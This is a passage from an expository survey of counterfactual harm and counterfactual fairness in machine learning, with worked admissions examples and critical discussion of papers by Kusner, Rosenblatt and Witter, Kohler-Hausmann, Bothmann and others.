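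Sarvet and Stensrud reply that more people will generally die when policymakers act on such preferences. For example, a strongly harm-averse agent would leave patients untreated rather than give them treatment 2. The extra deaths are visible, but no one can check how much harm was avoided, because patients almost never learn what would have happened otherwise. They also doubt that medical ethics requires the counterfactual definition. A doctor may follow the standard of care by prescribing a new drug that works as well as the old one on average, even though some patients would have done better on the old one. Dawid and Senn (2023) go further in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, calling the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and defending standard decision theory.

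For yes-or-no outcomes, the two sides make the same decisions if harm and benefit have equal weight, because only p₁ − p₀ then matters, and a trial can measure it. If harm counts w times as much as benefit, the score for treatment 2 compared with no treatment is 0.3 − (w − 1)h. With w = 3, this score could be between −0.1 and 0.3. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest minimizing the largest possible regret. This favours treating, because treating could score at most 0.1 below not treating, while not treating could score as much as 0.3 below treating. A rule that maximizes the worst possible score favours not treating. A larger trial wouldn't resolve this disagreement, so Sarvet and Stensrud object that choosing between such rules adds another subjective judgement.

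Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that researchers can learn more by combining a trial with records of what patients choose for themselves. In their example, a drug reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points, yet the combined data show that 21 percent of all men would die within the year if they took the drug and survive if they did not. Their wording could be misread as 21 percent of only the men who would survive without the drug. They conclude that an analysis based on averages would miss this harm.

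Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the same data also reveal averages for men who would choose the drug and men who would not. Their figures imply the following death rates:

| Men | Share of all men | Die with the drug | Die without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Would not choose it | 30% | 100% | 30% |
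| All | 100% | 51% | 79% |

The drug harms only men who would not choose it. They make up 30 percent of all men, and the drug harms 70 percent of them, or 21 percent of all men. A doctor can identify the men who would not choose the drug by asking about their preferences, without making any claim about individual counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud prove a general result for yes-or-no outcomes. If the trial and the records describe the same population, the combined data establish counterfactual harm exactly when the treatment does worse on average in at least one of two groups, those who would choose it and those who would not.

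The proof counters Mueller and Pearl's claim that only a counterfactual analysis can detect such harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues disagree about how much weight to give a detected or possible harm, which the proof doesn't address.

### Harm rates in training and in prediction

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses harm rates despite their uncertainty. Its definition of harm can compare any two actions, but its training method compares each action with a single reference action, which avoids circular rankings. The method reduces each outcome by β times the estimated probability that the chosen action turned out worse than the reference action would have.

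To estimate that probability, the method assumes that the data include everything that influences both the action and the outcome. It also assumes a correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions. If both outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Suppose the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 24 percent if ρ is 0, 16 percent if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. The data can't determine ρ, so the paper recommends trying several values.

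The researchers tested the method on artificial records of 8,916 HIV patients, with four drug combinations. A policy trained only on outcomes had an estimated harm rate of 26.8 percent. With β between 3 and 7 and ρ between 0 and 1, the penalty reduced this to between 6.5 and 13 percent, while the average outcome fell by 6 to 19 percent. A loss of 19 percent could matter to patients, although the paper calls the outcomes comparable. The paper also lists the same 26.8 percent for every value of ρ, even though its formula makes the harm rate depend on ρ, so the results don't show how much the estimates depend on the assumed value of ρ.

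*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* uses bounds to ask how much harm an AI expects its decisions to cause. It assumes that the AI acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts how often each decision succeeds. Suppose a decision succeeds 80 percent of the time and the baseline decision 50 percent. The AI may then expect its decision to cause harm in anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of cases. One AI could believe that its decision fails only where the baseline would also have failed, and another that the baseline would have succeeded every time its decision fails. Both would have the same success rates, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from those rates alone. (The theorem as printed gives 30 to 50 percent, which is the range for both decisions succeeding, but the paper's definition of harm leads to 0 to 20.)

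The paper also covers an AI whose beliefs are only roughly accurate. If its estimate of each success rate could be off by 10 percentage points, the upper limit rises from 20 to 30 percent. To narrow the range, an observer would need evidence about the AI's internal model.

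## Counterfactual fairness: what changes when a person's group changes

We measure harm by changing what someone did and keeping the affected person as they were. For counterfactual fairness, we instead change a fact about the person, such as race or sex, and ask whether the decision would have been the same. Race and sex can affect schooling, income and much else, so we also have to decide which of the person's other traits change with them.

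Kusner and colleagues call the fact that changes a protected attribute and write it A. X stands for everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ for the prediction behind the decision. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if an intervention had set A to a′. Both sides are conditional on the person's actual group and record, because these are the evidence about the person's background factors. As with the glaze on Carla's vase, other traits change only if the attribute affects them. The definition doesn't require accuracy. As Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out, a predictor that flips a coin satisfies it.

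### One applicant in two groups

Suppose a college admits anyone whose grades and test score add up to at least 140. A is 1 for applicants from a group whose schools are badly funded, and 0 for everyone else. Grades G and test scores T follow these equations:

G = 70 − 10A + U₁

T = 30 + 0.5G − 6A + U₂

Bad schools lower the grades of group 1's members by ten points, and each point lost in grades lowers the test score by half a point. Members of group 1 lose another six points on the test because its questions rely on experiences that few of them have had. U₁ and U₂ are background factors, such as talent and luck, that don't depend on the group.

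Dina belongs to group 1. Her grades are 66 and her test score is 60. Her total is 126, so the college rejects her. Her background factors are U₁ = 66 − 60 = 6 and U₂ = 60 − 57 = 3. If we keep these factors fixed and change her group to A = 0, her grades become 76 and her test score becomes 30 + 38 + 3 = 71. Her total would then be 147 and the college would admit her, so the rule is unfair to her.

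A cruder test changes the group in Dina's record and leaves the rest of the record alone:

| | Actual record | Only the group changed | Grades and score recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 66 | 66 | 76 |
| Test score | 60 | 60 | 71 |
| Total | 126 | 126 | 147 |
| Decision | Reject | Reject | Admit |

The college's rule doesn't use the group, so it passes the cruder test for every applicant. That test can also reject a rule that is counterfactually fair. Membership of group 1 lowers everyone's total by 10 + 5 + 6 = 21 points, so the college could add 21 points to the totals of group 1. Dina would then have 147 points in both worlds, and the rule would be counterfactually fair. But if someone changed only the group in her record, she would lose the 21 points and her place, so the rule would fail the cruder test.

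Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer who looks only at the car's colour overcharges them, while one who also looks at race can correct for their taste in cars. In a linear model, ordinary regression on both colour and race makes this correction. This fails if race also affects the outcome in some other way, because the regression then includes that effect in its prediction.

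Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, also reject the cruder test, since an applicant of another gender would probably have had a different income. To check a classifier, they drop every feature that the attribute affects and run the classifier on the rest, so nobody has to work out what the applicant would have earned. In their example, a married loan applicant becomes divorced, income and work experience drop out, and the probability of a loan stays at 60 percent. For Dina, though, this method would leave no features to run the classifier on, because her group affects both her grades and her test score.

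### Three levels of assumptions and the law-school data

We knew the equations for Dina's college because we made them up. In practice someone has to assume them, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions, from weakest to strongest:

- Level 1 uses only recorded traits that the attribute doesn't affect. This takes little causal knowledge, but there are often few such traits or none.
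- Level 2 adds hidden factors, such as knowledge, that influence the recorded traits partly by chance. A person's record then gives a probability for each value of the hidden factors.
- Level 3 assumes that the attribute and the hidden factors together determine the recorded traits exactly. We can then calculate the hidden factors, as we did for Dina. They are often residuals, the differences between a person's scores and those the model predicts from the attribute alone.

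In 2017, they tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and scores on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both the earlier grades and the LSAT, which left nothing for Level 1 to use. They compared four predictors by root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake:

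| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

To test whether the full and unaware predictors were fair, they assumed the Level 2 model was true, used it to generate students with either their actual or a changed race or sex, and compared the predictions. The full predictor was unfair for every change of race they tried but not for a change of sex. The unaware predictor showed a similar pattern but came closer to being fair. Changing sex made little difference because, in the fitted model, sex had almost no effect on earlier grades or the LSAT.

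These verdicts are only as reliable as the Level 2 model that produced them. The Level 3 model has a more visible problem, which involves its assumption that the LSAT residuals don't depend on race or sex. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, repeated the experiment with the students divided into four groups by race and sex, and found that the residuals differed clearly between the groups. A predictor built from these residuals is fair if the Level 3 model is correct, but the data suggest that it isn't. The same test found no such difference in the Level 2 estimates of knowledge.

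### Same grades, different counterfactuals

Even a model that fits the data perfectly may give the wrong comparison world. In a version of the example without the test, grades follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 8 and an average of 70 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The college adds ten points to the grades of group 1 and admits anyone with at least 72. Dina's 66 becomes 76, so she gets in.

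Two models fit these grades equally well:

- In the shared-factor model, one background factor affects a person's grades in the same way in either group. Dina is 6 points above her group's average, so in group 0 she would have had 76. The college would have admitted her there too, and the rule is fair.
- In the separate-factor model, each person has one factor for group 0 and another, unrelated one for group 1. Dina's 66 then reveals nothing about her grades in group 0. They would have been 70 on average, with a 40 percent chance of reaching 72. The college admits her for certain in one world and probably rejects her in the other, so the rule is unfair.

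Other models give results in between. If the two factors have a correlation of 0.5, Dina's expected grades in group 0 are 73 and her chance of admission is 56 percent. The correlation ρ that left harm rates uncertain also makes this counterfactual uncertain. Silva, one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, stresses that no experiment could distinguish models that differ in this way. Even if we could assign people to groups at random, the models would predict the same grades in each group.

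The separate-factor model is hard to believe, because it implies that hard work and talent in one group would not carry over to the other. But the shared-factor model is also extreme, because it implies that bad schools lower every pupil's score by exactly ten points. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating such assumptions as provisional conjectures. They also mention a way to enforce approximate fairness in several competing models at once. *PC-Fairness* (2019) instead calculates upper and lower bounds on the unfairness when the data don't determine it.

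### Letting some effects through

So far, changing a person's group has also changed everything the group affects. Some people would object that a college may consider grades even if bad schools lowered them, because grades show how well prepared an applicant is. Path-specific versions of fairness allow for this. Like path-specific harm, they carry the change only along chosen causal paths, here the ones someone has judged unfair.

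In the version with both grades and a test, suppose the college regards the effect on grades as acceptable and the direct effect on the test as unfair. Dina's grades stay at 66, and her test score becomes 30 + 33 + 3 = 66. Her total of 132 is still too low, so the college would have rejected her either way and its original rule is fair to her. The rule is still unfair to members of group 1 with totals from 134 to just under 140, who would have got in with the 6 points they lost on the test. The college could fix this by adding 6 points instead of 21.

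If it makes the opposite judgement, accepting the test's direct effect but not the effect of bad schools, Dina's grades become 76 and her test score becomes 30 + 38 − 6 + 3 = 65. Her total is then 141 and she would have got in, so the original rule is unfair to her. The two cases use the same equations and the same background factors for Dina, and differ only in which route is judged unfair.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) calls a variable like the grades in the first case a resolving variable, meaning the attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The paper's example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Anyone who treats the choice of department as resolving would look only for other effects of sex on admission.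 Someone who thinks discrimination shaped that choice would not treat it as resolving, and admission data can't settle the disagreement.

They also consider proxies, such as names, which reveal the attribute and should not affect the decision. They intervene on the proxy rather than the attribute, partly because it is hard to say what an intervention on race would be. Suppose a proxy P adds βP points to some feature X. A score proportional to X − βP passes their test, because intervening on P changes X and βP by the same amount. Leaving P out of the score would not be enough, since X would still depend on P.

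Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, write the comparison as a nested counterfactual, Y(a, M(a′)), which is the outcome if the attribute were set to a but the intermediate variables M had the values they would have had under a′. They find the same idea in a 1996 American employment discrimination case, in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". On their reading, a woman's qualifications stay as they are while the employer responds to her as if she were a man. The cruder test of Dina's record makes this kind of comparison. It would be the right test for a college that accepted every effect of the group on grades and test scores and worried only about admissions officers favouring one group.

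Nabi and Shpitser remove the unfair effect by finding the probability distribution closest to the real one among those where the effect is zero or small. They describe this distribution as a hypothetical "fair world". But their constraint applies to an average, and Kusner and colleagues warn that an average effect of zero can hide discrimination, just as it can hide harm. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) adds that averaging over intermediate variables disregards what they reveal about the individual. In Dina's case, this would mean ignoring the six points by which her grades exceed her group's average.

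### Does it amount to equal admission rates?

Demographic parity is a simpler standard that needs no causal model. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so a college that satisfies it admits the same share of applicants from each group. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity.

One half of their argument is sound under their assumptions. If a predictor uses only background factors, and these have the same distribution in every group, then its predictions also have the same distribution in every group. Silva agrees but notes that this case doesn't cover every counterfactually fair predictor. Suppose a college favours local applicants, and fewer members of group 1 live nearby, but group membership has no causal effect on where people live. Switching someone's group then changes neither their address nor the decision,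 so the rule is counterfactually fair, yet it admits a smaller share of group 1.

The other half is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the person's hidden factor, and define a new predictor that reports this factor. Since the attribute doesn't affect the hidden factor, changing a person's group doesn't change the prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

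The college that adds ten points to the grades of group 1 is a counterexample to this. Its rule satisfies demographic parity, because the adjusted grades have the same bell curve in both groups and 40 percent of each get in. Under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction, Dina's adjusted grade of 76 is her hidden factor and stays at 76 when her group changes. But in the separate-factor model, her grades in group 0 would most likely have been below 72. Silva gives a counterexample with the same structure and says that the proof wrongly treats a mathematical construct as a real cause.

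Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their result assumes the designer can choose the model, so it shows only that some model would make the rule fair. Dina can't learn from it what would have happened to her, but it does show that an auditor shouldn't accept a claim of counterfactual fairness without examining the causal model behind it.

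They also tested two simple methods that move each student from their position within their own group to the same position in the whole population. On the law-school data, these methods had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3 in the same tests. The simple methods also preserve the order of students within each group, whereas the predictors of Kusner and colleagues changed it a lot. Rosenblatt and Witter think that preserving the order makes a method more trustworthy. Silva questions why a fair predictor should keep the order produced by one that may be unfair.

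### What the requirement can cost

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated college admissions under several causal definitions of fairness. Race affected the 100,000 simulated applicants' educational opportunities, which affected their preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test score and could admit a fixed share of applicants. For each definition, the researchers computed the fair policy that best served a mix of two goals, more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. In every case, some policy not bound by the definition produced more of both.

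Under counterfactual fairness, the best the college could do was to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. The proof rests on a simple fact about averages:

1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission under some fair policy.
2. If their race had been different, they might have had any of a range of test scores. Fairness requires their average chance of admission over those scores to equal their actual chance.
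3. An average can equal the highest value only if every value in it is the highest. So everyone in the other group has that same chance.
4. The other group's chance must in turn equal the average chance in the first group, so everyone there has it too.

The proof assumes that an applicant could have had any test score in the other world. It fails if race shifts every score by the same amount, because a college can then set a different threshold for each group. For example, in Dina's shared-factor model, a ten-point bonus is fair and the college can still select on grades, while in the separate-factor model only a lottery is fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a constant shift unrealistic, and without one their result implies a lottery. Adding a trait that race doesn't affect, such as age, helps little, since the college could then select by age but still not by test score.

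In this model, someone who cares only about graduates and diversity has no reason to adopt counterfactual fairness. Someone who values equal treatment for its own sake might accept fewer graduates to get it, but would probably hesitate to accept a lottery. Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions suggests a compromise. A college could require its predictions of academic success to be counterfactually fair and then add other goals, such as a minimum intake from some group, when choosing whom to admit. The admissions decisions might then no longer be counterfactually fair.

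A fair prediction also does not change the unfair conditions in the world. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) therefore apply the comparison to policies. In one example, a subsidy for moving house raises a person's income over ten years by $150,000 if they belong to the majority and by $100,000 if they belong to the minority. If there is one applicant from each group and money for only one subsidy, maximizing total income means giving it to the majority applicant. The method limits how much anyone may gain from a policy because of their group. If the limit is below $50,000, the subsidy goes to the minority applicant and total income is $50,000 lower.

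### When decisions follow one another

An unfair decision can affect the information used to make the next one. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with data from PowerED, a program to reduce opioid painkiller misuse. Each week for 12 weeks, a learning agent gave every patient a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a human counsellor, based partly on the pain the patient reported. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons. An agent could therefore underestimate their pain and give them fewer of the expensive human calls, even if it never sees their ethnicity.

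A policy is counterfactually fair in this setting if, at every step, it would choose each action with the same probability had the patient belonged to another group. Zhang and colleagues estimate what a patient would have reported in another group by matching ranks, so someone at the 70th percentile of pain scores in one group gets the score at the 70th percentile in the other. For later weeks, the method compares patients with the same previous action and uses the estimated scores from the week before. The agent then learns from a list of the patient's scores in every group. If the estimates are right, this list is the same whichever group the patient actually belongs to, so any policy based on it is fair.

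Matching ranks is more flexible than adding a constant, because it allows group membership to disadvantage some people more than others. But it still assumes that people would keep their rank in the other group, which rules out the separate-factor model.

The researchers measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would have been different in the other group. On the records of 207 patients, the results for three of the methods were:

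| Attribute | Agent sees the attribute | Agent doesn't see it | Rank matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Ethnicity | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Sex | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Rank matching did best except on sex, where hiding the attribute was slightly better. However, Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures with their own method's estimates of the other world, which may favour it. In simulations where they knew the true counterfactuals, rank matching was still fairer than every alternative except choosing at random, but it earned less reward than the agents that ignored fairness. We can't tell from the patient data how much reward it would lose in practice, because every method had an estimated value between 56.9 and 57.5, and even random choice scored about 57.

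The definition holds all past actions fixed, much as the stepwise baseline does for side effects. If an earlier program had withheld human calls from Hispanic patients, those calls would also be missing in the comparison world, and a policy could count as fair under the definition without making up for them.

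## Disputes over the fair comparison world

Judging whether a decision is counterfactually fair requires knowing how it would have turned out for the same person in another group, and the data often aren't enough to tell. Some critics make the more basic objection that "the same person, but of another race" doesn't describe any definite world, so there is no fact to find.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to comparisons that change only a person's race because of what race is. She holds that racial categories come from a history of slavery, colonization and segregation, not from biology. Because of that history, a person's race affects how others interpret everything else about them, so we can't change it and leave an otherwise identical person. If we insist on changing race alone, we can change only its signs, such as skin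 colour or a name. She separates this objection from the practical problem that nobody can change a driver's race at the moment of a police stop. People can work around that problem, as the comedian Eddie Murphy did in a 1984 television sketch when he put on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man.

### Parts of a category and effects of it

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the objection to causal models in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* These models assume modularity, so each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that we can alter without disturbing the others. Suppose a model treats Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection as effects of being Catholic, and we intervene to replace Mass with a Saturday service at a Jewish temple. Modularity implies that if every Catholic made this change, being Catholic would keep its meaning and all its other effects.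 Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. They compare the intervention to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves something other than water.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex. At Berkeley, 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants got in, and Pearl's diagram separates a direct effect of sex on admission from an effect through the choice of department. Separating them requires treating sex as distinct from the pattern of who applies to study mathematics. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. They would instead draw diagrams of what makes up a category and ask how its meaning would change if those parts changed.

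This objection is most damaging to path-specific fairness. To keep Dina's grades at 66 while changing her group, we have to separate her group from its badly funded schools, which may be part of what belonging to that group involves. Ordinary counterfactual fairness lets the schooling change too, but it still requires background factors, such as talent, to mean the same thing in both groups.

A defender could reply that Dina is asking about one application, in a society whose categories stay as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can be exceptions, like a Catholic who rejects the Pope and never goes to Mass, but they answer that data about individuals matter only as evidence of general relations between categories. That answer suits a researcher studying how sex affects admissions better than Dina, who wants to know about her own case. But any estimate of the grades she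 would have had in another group has to come from those general relations.

### When Nora's life would have diverged

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the claim that Nora would have been admitted if she had not been Latina. They argue that this claim is problematic under each of the main theories of race. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct tied to power and injustice, they doubt that we can vary it for one person in isolation. If race is a biological trait, it is easy to change in a model, but they consider this view scientifically outdated.

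The step about social constructs is the weakest. Citizenship is also a social construct, and we can sensibly ask how someone would have fared as a citizen of another country. Race is a harder case mainly because no official act determines it on a particular day.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how Lewis's weights could apply to social facts. They suggest that near worlds might have to avoid big violations of our views about social categories, just as Lewis's near worlds avoid big violations of natural law. They leave the details to further research.

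Even without such an addition, the weights give some guidance, though it is awkward for counterfactual fairness. They favour a long perfect match with actual history, followed by a small divergence. If we suppose that Nora had different ancestors, the worlds diverge before her birth. Approximate similarity after that point counts for little or nothing, so the ranking does little to keep her talents or school record close to the actual ones. Kusner and colleagues keep her background factors fixed by assumption, and that assumption makes the person in the other world count as Nora. If we suppose only that the admissions officer took her for non-Latina, the worlds can diverge minutes before the decision, and her life up to then stays the same.

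Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten kinds of question for designers to answer openly, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and whether the verdict on Nora stays the same when they switch from possible worlds to causal models. They don't conclude that designers must give up counterfactuals.

### Changing the name on a résumé

Audit studies create the late divergence experimentally by changing only what a decision-maker perceives. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most researchers in causal inference now define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes audit studies as a widely accepted gold standard for detecting discrimination.

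In the best-known example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent four per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and gave one résumé in each pair a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

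The strongest reply to the critics is to compare résumés that differ only in the name, because that comparison is well defined. Kohler-Hausmann answers that changing the name may change more than the candidate's apparent race. If the name also affects how an employer reads the address or the work history, the employer is in effect judging a different candidate.

That affects what we can conclude from the gap in calls, but it doesn't cast doubt on the gap itself. An employer who disliked long names would also produce a gap, and nobody would call it racial discrimination. To call the real gap discrimination, we need to know what the names mean to employers and why acting on that meaning is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that we can detect discrimination only by reasoning about what makes the action wrong, not by finding a counterfactual difference.

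Perceived race isn't a simple variable either. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't agree on what they perceive as race. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 court case about a North Carolina sheriff that involved a study in which two observers counted traffic violations by drivers who "looked Hispanic". The judge excluded the study, partly because the observers had no stated standard. An experimenter who assigns names avoids this problem, but still has to decide which names stand for which race.

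Audits also cover only the moment of decision. An audit of Dina's college would find nothing, because it can't detect how bad schools affected her grades and test score.

### A world where the group has no effect

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, try to include such earlier effects without putting anyone in another group. They propose a fictitious, normatively desired world where protected attributes have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome a model predicts. They change the equations to describe this world, whereas counterfactual fairness keeps the equations and changes a person's group.

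In Dina's case, we delete the terms containing A. She still belongs to group 1, but she gets the grades and test score she would have had in group 0, so the college admits her. The two approaches differ for an applicant from group 0, who would lose 21 points by changing groups but loses none when we delete the terms.

Nobody has data from this world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by altering real records, which they call warping:

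1. They draw a causal graph and choose a reference group.
2. For the first trait that the attribute affects, they give each person the value at the same rank in the reference group, comparing people of the same age and sex.
3. They repeat this for each later trait and finally for the outcome itself.
4. They train and test the prediction model on the altered data, and alter new people's records before making predictions about them.

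They illustrated this with records from the debate over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. White defendants were the reference group. Warping lowered the predicted risk of non-white defendants by 9.2 percentage points on average and hardly changed the average for white defendants. One non-white man of 63 had 23 prior offences, which warping reduced to 15, and his predicted risk fell from 83 to 30 percent. The lower count explains only part of the fall, because the model trained on warped data also gave each offence a third of its former weight.

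*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) tested warping and a related method called fairadapt. One test used 25 simulated sets of credit applications, for which the researchers could also generate data from the desired world. The other used 83,808 real mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 68 percent of white applicants and 49 percent of Black applicants. In the table, parity is 1 if both groups get favourable predictions equally often. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

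| Data for training and testing | Parity, simulated | AUC, simulated | Parity, mortgages | AUC, mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.809 | 0.716 |
| Desired world | 0.987 | 0.897 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.712 |
| Warping | 0.982 | 0.893 | 0.994 | 0.713 |

Both methods nearly closed the gap between groups with almost no loss in AUC. But the altered data contain altered outcomes, so these AUC figures don't measure how well the models predict what lenders actually did.

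In another test, Leininger and colleagues trained models on the original data and gradually pushed them towards equal predictions for both groups. Performance fell on the original test data but rose on the altered data. They take this as a sign that the altered data resemble the desired world. However, such models will tend to perform better on altered data in which the groups have equal outcomes, whether or not the original differences were unjust. The test can therefore confirm that a difference has been removed without showing that it should have been.

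The method starts from a judgement about which effects of the protected attribute are legitimate. Leininger and colleagues say that equal outcome rates are justified if we attribute the real-world differences entirely to historical discrimination and biased data. Anyone who thinks some effects are legitimate would keep the causal arrows that represent them. The framework allows this, but Bothmann and colleagues prefer to remove every effect because they think many current laws require it. Removing every effect would be a mistake in some medical decisions. Kasirzadeh and Smart mention prostate cancer screening as a field where researchers consider it acceptable to use race.

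The reference group matters too. Leininger and colleagues note that warping in the opposite direction removes the attribute's effect just as well. But if we lowered group 0 to the level of group 1, Dina would keep her total of 126 and still miss a fixed threshold of 140, and many applicants from group 0 would miss it too.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies to this approach. Deleting a group's effects one by one still assumes modularity, and a race that had no effect on anyone's life might not be what we mean by a race.

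### The same person with a different history

Bynum and colleagues keep the group and the equations fixed and ask which changes in background conditions would explain a different outcome for people as they are or could be.

Their method divides the background factors into ones a person could have changed and ones they could not, such as the protected attribute. In the simplest version, the unchangeable factors keep their actual values and the others take new values drawn from the whole population. We then keep only the histories that lead to the decision of interest. The designer also chooses an opportunity set of traits that represent a person's chances, such as job qualifications. The distribution of these traits across the remaining histories is the person's counterfactual opportunity. A rule gives individuals equal opportunity if each person's distribution matches the population's.

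In their hiring example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority or is qualified. Suppose the two groups are the same size, skill follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anyone above 0 is qualified. A minority applicant is qualified in every history where she gets an offer, but a majority applicant is qualified in only half of the histories where he gets one, because he gets an offer whatever his skill. The figure for the whole population is two thirds, so the rule is unequal. Reaching this verdict does not require asking what the minority applicant would have been like as a member of the majority.

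Effort is the distance between a person's actual traits and the traits they would have in histories with the other outcome, measured by a function the designer chooses. Suppose the minority applicant's skill is −1, and the designer measures effort as the average increase in skill she needs. Her skill averages 0.8 in the histories where she gets an offer, so the effort is 1.8. If we instead draw her alternative skill from a bell curve centred on −1, which favours histories close to her own, the effort falls to about 1.5. No history leads to rejection for a majority applicant, so the effort needed to reach that outcome is undefined.

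Bynum and colleagues also simulated two applicant pools with age as the protected attribute. When age-related circumstances affected neither of two job qualifications, every model that ignored age and those circumstances gave equal opportunity under the backtracking criterion. When the circumstances affected one qualification, no model did, and even random decisions failed. Random decisions always satisfy counterfactual fairness, but the backtracking criterion can fail because of how applicants acquired their qualifications, regardless of how the employer uses them.

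The designer can reverse that verdict by judging the imbalance morally acceptable and leaving the unbalanced qualification out of the opportunity set. Models that avoid this qualification and the age-related circumstances then pass easily. Similarly, in the law-school data, all four predictors failed when the opportunity set included the LSAT score, even one that was fair by the standard of Kusner and colleagues.

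Deciding which conditions are changeable is also a judgement. Dina is 14 points short of the threshold. If her schools count as unchangeable but her talent and effort count as changeable, she needs grades about 9.3 points higher, since each extra point also raises her test score by half a point. An applicant from group 0 with the same background factors needs no improvement. Comparing the two applicants shows the unfairness, but a report on Dina alone would make the shortfall look like something for her to fix.

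### Which average to compare with

Auditors also have to choose a baseline when they compare the reasons behind a model's decisions. A common method, integrated gradients, explains an applicant's score by comparing the applicant with a reference point. Each feature's contribution is the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value, multiplied by the model's average sensitivity to that feature along the path between the two points.

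Gideon Popoola and John Sheppard used different reference points in two 2026 papers. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, they explain the model's prediction for each applicant twice, once against each group's average, and train the model to make the two explanations similar. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, they pair each applicant with a real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and similar finances, and explain both predictions against one shared average.

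The second paper defends the shared average with a small example. An applicant from group 0 earns 60,000 dollars, and the matched applicant from group 1 earns 62,000. The average incomes are 50,000 and 55,000. If the model gives income the same weight for everyone, the contributions in thousands of dollars are:

| Reference point | Applicant from group 0 | Applicant from group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own average | 60 − 50 = 10 | 62 − 55 = 7 |
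| Group 0's average for both | 60 − 50 = 10 | 62 − 50 = 12 |

With separate averages, income seems to count less for the person who earns more. The gap comes from the 5,000-dollar difference between the averages, not from the model. With a shared average, the difference of 2 is the real difference in income.

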